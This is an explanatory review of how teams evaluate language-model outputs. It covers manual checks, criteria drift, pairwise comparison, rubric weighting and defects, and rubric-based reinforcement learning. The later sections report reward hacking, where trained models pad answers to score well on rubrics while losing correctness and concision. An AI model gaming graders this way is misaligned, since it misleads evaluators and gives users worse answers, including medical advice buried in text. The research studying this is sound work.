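These features do not support the conclusion equally well. Reasonable disagreement about quality is likely to last, but the effort of learning new tools may disappear if tools become easier to use. The gap between general models and particular products is at least as much a reason to write one's own criteria as to do without criteria.

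The participants were also less attached to informal checks than a reader of the argument would expect. One called the team's own practice "not at all scientific", and 11 were trying to turn improvised methods into reusable ones. The researchers acknowledge that presenting some challenges as fundamental reflects their own perspective, and that they recorded what people said they did without observing it. They recruited through professional networks, which may have favoured people already interested in evaluation. Nineteen interviews can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is or whether a team that replaced its vibe checks would have built a worse product.

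### What surveys and repositories show

A larger study at Microsoft gives some idea of how common manual judgement is. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 employees and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 responses, 182 covered work on language-model features. Asked about the hardest part, one interviewee answered, "What is a bug?" In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said that teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said that teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, describing 76.6% as the share of effort that goes into manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams that have proper evaluation.

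The Microsoft teams were already working on better ways to measure quality. About 57% of respondents had developed custom metrics with colleagues and experts, 51% had used a model as a judge, and 43% had written checks that accept a range of answers. Only 30% ran evaluations automatically on a schedule, which does not require a better definition of quality. The response rate was below 3%, so these percentages may not represent even Microsoft. They also measure what people reported, not whether manual checking was needed.

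Repositories show what developers committed to code. Hasan and colleagues' finding that prompts appear in around 1% of agent tests comes from 759 test functions, which they classified by hand. Tests of the model took about 5% of the effort in this study, compared with 24–30% in older machine-learning applications. Only about four of the 382 functions from applications used DeepEval, which can use a judge model to grade an output. But the researchers looked only at Python functions in files with conventional test names, so they would have missed the writing assistant's spreadsheet.

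Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examining 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of the projects and evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in 49.7%. This does not contradict the 1%, because a project with a thousand unit tests and one evaluation script counts towards the 49.7%. Many of these evaluations also check the agent's actions rather than its prose. Those for Google's Gemini CLI, for example, check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. The study shows that such files exist, but not that anyone runs them or that they catch bad outputs.

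Beginners also turn to manual checks. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examines reports from 99 students in 21 teams on how they tested applications built around a language model for a university course. Most often, they explored the application by hand with a goal in mind, such as trying unusual inputs. The next most common approach was improvised testing with no plan. Some teams wrote unit tests for the code around the model. The students had learned ordinary testing methods and were graded on using them, so they knew how to write a unit test, but they had one lecture on prompts and no instruction in testing them. Their reports show what trained programmers try first, and a professional team with two years of customer complaints might test differently.

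### Immature practice

All this evidence could also mean that teams check outputs by hand because they haven't yet learned to do better. Developers neglect tests even when they know what the right result is. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 bugs that developers had fixed in five frameworks. The layer that connects the framework to models had the most bugs, about a quarter of the total, but only 47% of the fixes there came with a test. Tacit knowledge can't explain the missing tests, because someone who has just fixed a bug knows what the code should have done.

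*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that developers' tests for real agent systems ran, on average, fewer than half of the lines of code and fewer than 40% of the branches, the alternative paths the code can take. Huo and colleagues add that ordinary testing tools were not built for outputs that vary, and call for assertions about repeated runs and better ways to replay a trace. Nahar and colleagues also found poor choices at Microsoft, where teams used a judge model to check whether generated code had valid syntax, which an ordinary program can determine exactly.

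Defenders of informal judgement can reply that most of this concerns the code around the model, and that better replay tools would reduce the manual work but wouldn't settle which replies are acceptable. They can also point to teaching, where people have graded with rubrics for a long time and still disagree with the totals their own marking produces.

That reply is sound, but it justifies much less manual checking than teams now do. Some of the lead's checks, such as noticing that a returns label will arrive too late, could be written into the specification but haven't been. Others, such as hearing that a reply sounds rehearsed, may be impossible to write as rules. The surveys and repository studies don't separate the two kinds, so they can't show how common the second is. A study that followed the same teams for several years could help by showing which manual checks they stop needing.

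### Comparing two replies

A team that accepts judging replies as a whole can still do it systematically. The simplest way is to show the expert two replies to the same message, without saying where they came from, and ask which is better. The expert doesn't have to define "good" or remember what a 7 out of 10 meant last month. Psychologists have used such *pairwise comparisons* since the 1920s, and some examiners now grade essays this way.

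Suppose the lead compares the replies that the shop's old and new prompts produce for 100 messages, and prefers the new prompt's reply 62 times. The Wilson interval for the true preference rate runs from about 52% to 71%, so the new prompt is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

To compare more than two versions, a team can give each one a strength and estimate the strengths from the results. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, version A with strength *a* beats version B with strength *b* with probability

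P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

A 62% preference corresponds to odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.63 to 1. If a third prompt beats the second by the same margin, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that the third will beat the first about 73% of the time. The lead therefore doesn't have to compare every pair, which would take 190 comparisons for 20 versions.

The formula assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. That assumption fails if the lead prefers A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity. Pairwise comparison also has no pass mark. If both replies give customers a deadline for returning parcels that they can't meet, the lead will choose the nicer reply, and the prompt that produced it will move up the ranking.

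One remedy is to compare the model's reply with a fixed standard, such as a reply an experienced colleague sent. The lead can then judge whether the model's reply is at least as good, or simply whether the shop would be content to send it.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) applies this kind of test to paid freelance work. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Each includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the work the freelancer delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

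The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So the test showed a large improvement over a year and distinguished between strong models, even without a detailed rubric for each project.

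The evaluators may be unable to list everything that makes an animation acceptable, but the researchers wrote down what they should look at, what they should compare it with and what they should decide. Others can inspect and repeat that procedure, which makes it more rigorous than a vibe check. Mazeika and colleagues later reviewed the rejected work and sorted the reasons for rejection, which included unusable files, missing parts and poor quality. The verdict came first and the reasons afterwards, as in Sadler's account.

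Consistency between evaluators matters more as scores rise. When agents fail nearly every project, chance alone produces high agreement. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would give the same verdict 95% of the time, but if each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time. High agreement on the 2025 results would therefore be weak evidence of how well people can judge the closer cases of 2026.

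The evaluators also only imagine being the client. A real client might reject competent work because it doesn't suit the brand, or accept weak work because the deadline is tomorrow. Evaluators, like anyone who reads outputs, may not recognise some faults, such as a staircase too steep to be legal.

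## Can criteria be fixed before anyone sees outputs?

The three views lead to different predictions about a support lead who writes criteria before reading replies. If a team can write quality down in advance, the lead's first list should cover most of what matters, and reading replies should lead only to small corrections. If people find criteria by reading, the lead should add important ones afterwards, and the new list should work better than the first on replies the lead hasn't seen. If part of the judgement can't be put into words, the lead will keep disagreeing with the list however often it changes.

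All three views allow for some revision, so evidence that people revise their criteria doesn't favor any of them. Choosing between them requires evidence on whether the revised criteria are better, and most studies have recorded only that the criteria changed.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

Shankar and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners while they used EvalGen. The participants were engineers, scientists, start-up executives and consultants who had built products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to build assertions for GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs on 100 tweets. The model had been prompted to extract up to three well-known names from each tweet, write a sentence about each name, and not extract hashtags.

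In EvalGen, a model first suggests criteria, which the user can edit. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some in Python and some as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the check that best matches those marks. Seven participants started with criteria and two with grading. One of the seven later said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

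The researchers saw two kinds of criteria drift, and the same five people showed both. They added criteria after seeing new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. As an example of reinterpretation, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output that contained something else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided that *most* of the names should be proper nouns.

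Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. A third participant began to question the rule after noticing that the outputs handled hashtags inconsistently, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

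These examples unevenly support the idea that people discover criteria by reading outputs. The hashtag rule was ambiguous, and a careful reader could have noticed that from the prompt alone, though the outputs made it easier to see. In the proper-noun case, the participants lowered their standard to match more closely what the model was already doing. They may have been right, if the first rule was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to a fault. If the support lead relaxed "never offer unauthorised compensation" to "rarely offer it" after reading 50 replies, few people would call that learning what a good reply is.

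Participants disagreed about how well the finished assertions matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The grading method probably added to the confusion, because one thumbs-up counted as passing every criterion, and three participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind. One of the three also admitted marking two outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

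Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine criteria completely before judging outputs. They doubt that the criteria might have settled after an hour or two, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model's outputs could start the changes again. This is plausible, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it. The conclusion is also easy to accept because it only rules out complete criteria. Supporters of written criteria can agree that a first draft is incomplete, so it would be more useful to know how much the draft misses.

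### Measuring how well assertions match grades

EvalGen reports two numbers for a set of assertions. An output fails if at least one assertion fails it. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that fail, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that fail. With coverage *C* and false failure rate *F*, the combined score is their harmonic mean after turning *F* around:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F)).

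A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. Assertions that reject everything have a coverage of 1, but their false failure rate is also 1, so their alignment is 0.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. One test used 100 product descriptions. Two of the researchers had marked 49 of them as bad. For EvalGen, the team chose four criteria: no negative reviews, no links, the right format and a word limit.

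| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 4 | 9 |
| Bad descriptions caught | 36 of 49 (73%) | 24 of 49 (49%) |
| Good descriptions rejected | 20 of 51 (39%) | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen's alignment is about 0.66, the harmonic mean of 0.73 and 0.61. Adding an assertion to a set cannot lower its coverage, so SPADE's nine assertions caught less than EvalGen's four because they checked the wrong things. One SPADE assertion searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used a judge model to check whether the description stayed positive.

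This result suggests that people should help choose the criteria, but it doesn't show when, because the team that chose them had already graded every description. The two tools also select assertions in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. In a second test, on notes from medical consultations, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. Human choice only reduced the number of assertions, from five to three. Even the better set for product descriptions would have rejected 20 good ones while catching 36 bad ones.

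Alignment also depends on grades that may change. Suppose the lead marks 30 of 100 refund replies as bad, and the shop's assertions catch 24 of them while rejecting 7 of the 70 good ones. Coverage is 80% and alignment is 85%. The lead then notices the returns-label problem and marks ten more replies as bad, all of which the assertions had passed. Coverage drops to 60% and alignment to 71%, although neither the replies nor the assertions have changed.

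### Criteria written before and after

All nine practitioners looked over the outputs before they opened EvalGen, so the study can't show what criteria they would have written without seeing any. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria both before and after people saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had been to a dietitian or had help from a tutor. Each person read three requests in one field, such as a question about diet and Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three model-written answers to each request and could revise their criteria or add new ones. Five language models did the same.

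The experts knew many of their criteria in advance. Before seeing an answer about breakfast cereal, dietitians had set limits on added sugar and targets for fibre and protein. The dietitians wrote an average of about 22 criteria each before seeing answers, but revised or added about 26 afterwards. The teachers averaged about 14 before and revised or added about 17 afterwards.

Many of the new criteria concerned presentation. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Their criteria about visual formatting rose from none to an average of 1.4. But the lay users had written an average of 1.8 formatting criteria each before they saw any answers, so the dietitians could have found some of what they missed by asking a patient.

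Other additions stayed close to the examples. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. The same dietitian's list also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. A general rule against restrictive diets would have covered all four and any others a model might suggest. After another answer began by telling the user that a product was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say so "right away".

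After reading the answers, experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria for features the answers already had, so their lists became more alike. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some criteria drift is *overfitting*, fitting a rule so closely to the examples that it works poorly on others. The models seemed most prone to this. People often added criteria because something in an answer was wrong or missing, while the models mostly described what was there. For a maths hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but a model that had read the answers asked for a breakdown of the next steps.

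The study had no group that spent another 15 minutes thinking without seeing answers, so some of the later criteria may have come from the extra time. The evidence that answers narrowed people's attention is also weak. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions in the first round and 0.6 in the second, but the second count includes only revised and new criteria. Dietitians who had already included a criterion about follow-up questions had no reason to write it again.

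Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then return to review outputs slowly, marking errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores. Writing the criteria first records what the expert originally wanted. Expert time is expensive, so the researchers advise the later review only if resources allow. They didn't test whether this order produces more reliable scores.

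### What people change when they refine criteria

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded these changes in more detail. They asked 15 of their coworkers at IBM to write criteria for a judge model, run it on a few outputs and keep adjusting until satisfied. The tasks were summarising an article, answering a staff question from a policy document and writing an inclusive invitation to an office party. When participants graded outputs one at a time, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific. The next most common change, at 18%, was switching to a different judge model, which leaves the criteria unchanged.

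Some of the specific wording was useful. One participant started with a rule that the invitation should be inclusive, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". But many criteria became too narrow to use on another text. One finished criterion for a good summary required it to describe a dress worn by the actress Vivien Leigh, including the price and date. This criterion could help grade summaries of that one article, but good summaries of any other article would fail it.

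The support lead could make the same mistake with the returns label by writing "The reply must not ask for the item by day 38," which fits only the first reply the lead went back and marked as a failure. "The customer must have 14 days after the label arrives" also applies to later replies.

Some participants changed the results they expected after reading the judge model's explanations. One said the judge had been more accurate and had exposed gaps in a hasty assessment, so some of these changes reflected learning. But a persuasive wrong explanation would also raise agreement. A team that tracks only agreement between the lead and the judge model can't tell whether the judge has learned the lead's standard or the lead has adopted the judge's.

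Making a criterion longer doesn't reliably improve it. In tests for *ResearchRubrics*, adding concrete examples to pass/fail criteria raised agreement between people and judge models by 3–4%, but agreement fell by 15–20% when a model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples. The researchers suspect that the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied six people who wrote a rubric, used it to revise a piece of writing and then returned to the rubric. The participants made an average of 1.9 rounds of changes before they were satisfied. One saw that the model was also using his "Organization" criterion to correct grammar, so he restricted it to structure. This change seems likely to help with other texts too, because it separates two qualities that any text can have.

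The participants' rubrics scored 7.5 points higher out of 100 after revision, but this is weak evidence that the new rubrics were better for grading. A language model scored them using the same "rubric of rubrics" that had guided the revisions, and the researchers didn't give the old and new rubrics to fresh graders.

In another of their experiments, 36 people designed rubrics without applying them to any writing. Those who could ask the tool to explain a rubric's score and see an example of a better one averaged 86.3, compared with 79.7 for those who saw only the scores for each criterion and 78.4 for those who got general comments. The same caution applies to these scores, but they suggest that criticism can improve the wording of a rubric before anyone reads an output. It may also be easier to judge the rubric and the essay separately. One of the six people who did both said that doing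 them together "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

### Changed minds and noisy grades

A grader who reverses a verdict may still be using the same criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a human, appeared both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a shift of more than about 4.4 points would be convincing evidence that a person's opinion had changed.

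The researchers also estimated how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change. People's priorities may therefore be steadier than their scores, which is some support for writing criteria down early. The support is limited because participants rated eight qualities the researchers supplied and never had to come up with their own.

Between the two occasions, the team tuned a system to choose AI-written ideas that matched the first ratings. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But ratings of the unchanged idea rose by even more, and the gain disappeared after subtracting each person's change on that idea. This correction is noisy because each person rated only one idea twice. The corrected effect could lie anywhere between a loss of 0.77 points and a gain of 0.45, so tuning may still have helped.

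The shop could easily copy this method by mixing ten old refund replies into each new batch without telling the lead which ones they are. If the lead now fails four replies that passed in March, the team should find out why before it blames the latest prompt for a lower pass rate.

### Separating learning from anchoring

The closest thing to a test on new examples comes from model training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, rewarded a small model for answers that scored well on human-written rubrics. They kept the rubrics fixed in one version of the training, and in another they had a second model repeatedly compare pairs of answers and add criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. Fixed rubrics can miss tricks that a model picks up during training, such as calling its own advice "the most relevant", which can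 fool a judge model.

The researchers then tested both versions on new prompts, using human-written rubrics that contained none of the added criteria. The model trained with the added criteria did better, and the largest improvement across all the team's tests was 8%. So criteria drawn from some outputs can improve others. However, a model found these criteria, and the experiment measured how well they worked for training, so it doesn't show that a person's revised criteria would grade new replies more accurately.

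Rezaei and colleagues also show mathematically that the total weight of the criteria missing from a rubric limits the error their absence introduces into training. The same reasoning applies to grading. Omitting three one-point criteria can make a reply's total wrong by at most three points, while omitting a single ten-point criterion can make it wrong by ten. A team can therefore start with an incomplete list if the omissions are minor, but it can't be sure they are, because it can't weigh criteria nobody has thought of.

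A direct experiment on people could work like this:

1. Thirty support leads write criteria from the same refund policy and customer messages, without seeing any replies. The researchers keep a copy of each list.
2. The researchers divide the leads into three groups at random. The first reads 50 replies and revises its lists. The second gets the same extra time but no replies. The third reads 50 replies with a deliberate quirk, such as a long apology at the start of each one.
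3. Fresh graders, who haven't seen those replies, apply the original or revised lists to replies to new messages. Some of these replies come from a different model.
4. A separate panel decides which of the new replies are acceptable, and the researchers calculate coverage and false failure rates against its verdicts.

If reading outputs teaches people something, the first group's revised lists should reject more of the bad new replies but no more of the good ones, and should improve more than the second group's. If the lists improve only on the replies the leads read, the leads were overfitting. If the third group starts to require long apologies, its members have *anchored* on the examples, letting what they happened to see set their standard. If the panel keeps rejecting replies that pass every version of the lists, that would strengthen the case that criteria can't capture everything.

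None of the studies above ran such a test. A full test would need about 150 bad replies for each version of the criteria to reliably tell 60% coverage from 75%, or 750 replies if one in five is bad. A shop can run a smaller, rougher test. The lead saves the first list of criteria, revises it after reading 50 replies, and asks two colleagues to grade 50 new ones, swapping lists halfway through. This won't detect a small improvement, but it should expose a criterion that fits only one customer.

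Criteria that pass this test can still go out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) describes *judge drift*, in which a fixed judge model gradually stops matching the standard people intend because the cases have changed. If the shop starts selling wardrobes, for example, a rule that gives customers 14 days to post the item makes little sense. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting how a team used a judge model, covers whether the criteria changed after the team tuned the judge and why the team stopped. If the shop dates each version of its list, it can regrade old replies with the new version to find out whether a falling pass rate comes from worse replies or stricter criteria.

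## Is a reply good if it passes every criterion?

A list of criteria can be up to date and still rank two replies in the wrong order. Suppose a customer writes on day 35 to ask for a refund on a coat. It arrived eight days late, after her father's birthday, so she has already posted it back.

One reply reads: "We're sorry your order arrived late. Because of the delay you can still return it, and we will refund the full £40. We will post you a returns label, and you will have 14 days from its arrival to send the item back. Your money should arrive within five days of our receiving it." This reply scores 30 out of 30 on the refund rubric, but it will annoy the customer because it explains how to return an item she has already sent back.

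Another reply reads: "I'm sorry the coat missed your father's birthday. It reached our warehouse this morning. The delay was our fault, so we have refunded the full £40, and you should have it by Friday." This is the better reply, but it scores 24/30, or 0.80, because it doesn't explain how to send the item back, which is worth six points.

One cause is that the rubric has no criterion for whether the reply takes account of what the customer wrote. If the support lead adds one worth eight points, the first reply scores 30/38, or 0.79, and the second 32/38, or 0.84.

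Another cause is that criteria interact. For this customer, a reply can meet the criterion about return instructions only by ignoring her message, but the formula still adds six points for meeting it. The lead could apply that criterion only to customers who still have the item. Without the new eight-point criterion, both replies would then score 24/24, so the worse reply would no longer score higher, but it would still tie with the better one.

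A rubric can also contain the right criteria but give them the wrong weights. If the lead adds the new criterion to the original rubric but gives it only two points, the first reply still scores higher, with 30/32 (0.94) against 26/32 (0.81), even though the second reply is better.

### Choosing better weights

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two simpler examples in which every criterion has the same weight. In one, a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France outscores an answer that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer includes a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, three overlapping criteria all reward an answer for making a recommendation, so it beats one that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours.

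One way to weight the criteria is to have a model compare them two at a time. The model chooses which matters more for the request, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If it chooses the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise, the two count as equal. The method puts these ratios into a table and calculates the weights that fit them best (the table's principal eigenvector). Suppose α is 2, and the model ranks stating the refund decision above both apologising and saying when the money will arrive, which count as equal. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

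Sometimes no weights fit, for example if the model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. The method then shows the model its earlier judgements and prompts it to reconsider. The resulting weights ranked answers more accurately than equal weights did on six collections of answer pairs with known preferences. But the method takes the criteria as given, so it could not have shown that the refund rubric should include a criterion for whether the reply takes account of the customer's message.

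### Damaging rubrics on purpose

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists weights among nine ways a rubric can fail. The list comes from three experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The researchers then introduced one type of defect at a time into 60 rubrics written by people, half for professional office work and half for command-line tasks. A model rewrote, merged or duplicated criteria, and code handled deletions. In the main test, the damage affected half of each rubric's criteria.

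To measure the damage, GPT-5.5 played a panel of five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. If *n* of *N* experts vote yes, the criterion's score is

(n − N/2) / (N/2),

which runs from −1 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Three votes out of five give 0.2. The table adds an invented refund example for each of four defects.

| Defect | How the researchers produced it | Refund example | Change in average score (office / command line) |
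|---|---|---|---|
| Easily gamed | Reward a surface sign, such as a keyword or length | "Mentions the delay at least twice" | −0.80 / −0.61 |
| Rigid | Demand one exact wording, order or method | "Apologises in the first five words" | −0.87 / −0.42 |
| Misaligned | Grade something the task did not ask for, or assume something false | "Recommends a replacement coat" | −0.65 / −0.45 |
| Redundant | Add a reworded copy of a criterion | "Expresses regret for the delay", beside the apology | No significant change overall |

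These figures measure changes in the rubrics. The researchers did not grade any answers with the damaged rubrics, so nobody knows how many verdicts each defect would have reversed. The panel's score is also a poor guide to redundancy, because both copies of an essential criterion look essential. The harm appears only in the total, where counting the apology twice in the refund rubric would make it worth 8 points out of 34 instead of 4 out of 30.

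Asking a model to find the defect did not work well. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right defect, or correctly said there was none, 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified the defect in 75% of damaged rubrics from 17 measurements, but these were differences between each damaged rubric and the original, which a team with only one version of its rubric can't calculate.

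The researchers also checked the weights in the undamaged rubrics. In 10 of the 48 that could be compared, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The people who wrote the rubrics may have been right and the simulated panel wrong, but the scoring rules have a weakness that depends little on who was right. On average, an answer could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential, meet all the others, and keep up to 95% of the marks. The refund rubric is stricter, but a reply that never says the shop will give a refund can still score 22/30, or 0.73, which is above the shop's release threshold of 0.7.

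### Recovering criteria from comments

If the lead's first list omits something important, the lead's comments on past replies may contain it. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tested whether a model could turn such comments into a reusable rubric. Their method works in a loop:

1. A model reads experts' comments on particular passages and writes an initial rubric. Each criterion describes when to comment, what to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples.
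2. Using the rubric, a model predicts what the expert would write about a given passage and records which criteria it used.
3. A judge model compares the predicted comment with the real one and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. A model revises the rubric after seeing each mismatch alongside the criteria behind it.

The researchers ran ten rounds, used a separate set of texts to choose the best rubric, and tested it on new texts. Across nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 with the refined one.

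Most of that gain came from artificial data. Only two tasks used comments written by people: one reviewer's comments on 12 research proposals, and feedback on 500 essays. Refined rubrics raised the proposal score from 3.00 to 3.42 and the essay score from 7.98 to 8.71. The gain on proposals is smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. For the other seven tasks, a model had written the comments from existing rubrics. In six of them, all the comments on a task came from a single rubric, and the average score rose from about 1.4 to 4.2. The experiment therefore shows that a model can largely reconstruct a rubric from comments based on one. It is much weaker evidence that a reviewer's own comments follow a rubric that a model could recover.

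In one example, a student's proposal listed heavy computing requirements as a limitation. The reviewer pointed out that training needs those resources but deployment doesn't, and asked whether this was actually an advantage. The model's predicted comment treated the limitation as relevant and missed the objection, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. The nine items in the refined rubric for proposals covered matters such as missing citations, vague methods and well-formulated limitations, but none could supply the reviewer's knowledge of how such systems run. A criterion such as "check whether each limitation is real" would help, but applying it takes the same knowledge.

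The method also gives the model the passages to comment on, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can notice that a passage needs a comment, which is an important part of expertise.

### Training a model against a rubric

Small defects matter more once developers use the score to improve the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, a judge model scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model has learned the easiest ways to score well. A team that tries 40 prompts and keeps the one with the best rubric score is doing something similar on a smaller scale, even if it never trains a model.

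*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a reply can pass the criteria without being good. In the first, the judge credits a criterion the reply doesn't meet. When GPT-4o-mini judged replies to medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often credited a criterion that required two things when the reply did only one.

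The second problem remained with a much more accurate judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared medical answers written before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

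Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics tend to contain. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list facts an answer should mention, but can't list every way it might be bloated or misleading. The refund rubric has three penalties worth 19 points against 30 points of rewards, which is better than most, but none is for length.

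*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to the way rubrics total their scores. It describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on rubrics similar to HealthBench's case-specific criteria. The model's score on those criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

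The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria and changed only the scoring, grouping related criteria and giving points for a group only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the consensus score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The score on case-specific criteria reached 35.0.

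In the refund rubric, the lead could group the reason (10 points) with the decision (8 points). A reply that never says the shop will refund the order would then score 12/30, or 0.40, instead of 0.73. But grouping also makes a reply lose more points when a criterion is bad. If the lead grouped return instructions with the date the money should arrive, the better reply about the birthday coat would lose eight points instead of six.

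A team can check for this weakness without training a model, by editing replies and grading them again. The researchers did this with answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase made. The shop could delete the refund decision from 20 good replies and see how far their scores fall.

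Neither study had clinicians compare the trained and untrained models' answers. Models judged them instead, and they may share a bias against long answers. The harm also varied by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, disagreed about science, and strongly preferred the trained model in creative and other writing. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that long answers had no advantage when models graded them against a rubric. Those answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which had presumably not been trained on that rubric, so the result suggests that a rubric can work well until somebody optimises for it.

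### When every reply passes

A criterion can also stop being useful because the model has learned to meet it. Training of this kind compares the answers to a single request, usually by subtracting their average score *μ* from each score *r* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ*:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ.

The model learns only from criteria on which its replies differ. If all eight replies to a customer apologise, each gets the same four points and the average also rises by four, so the apology doesn't affect what the model learns.

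*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced such exhausted criteria during training. The model being trained wrote eight video scripts for each request. When all eight earned full marks on a criterion, another model compared the scripts and wrote a new criterion about a difference between them that the remaining criteria didn't cover. At most three criteria could change at a time. In one example, all eight ghost stories included the elements the user had asked for, so the criterion for those elements was replaced with one that required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script got full marks on the new criterion, but another got none because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which explained none of the supernatural events.

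On new requests, the model trained this way averaged 75.80 out of 100, compared with 71.98 for a model trained with a fixed rubric for each request. New criteria that penalised a flaw worked better than ones that rewarded a strength, which produced an average of 73.96. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that rubrics contain too few penalties. Some replacement criteria also stopped distinguishing between replies. Of 846 that had done so and came up again unchanged in the second pass through the data, 207 no longer did.

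In this study, unlike the medical ones, people gave overall verdicts. Three raters judged each of 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script. The majority preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, and the other nine were ties or split votes. So a higher score can reflect an improvement that people notice, at least when the criteria keep changing. The raters were computer science PhD students, and screenwriters might choose differently.

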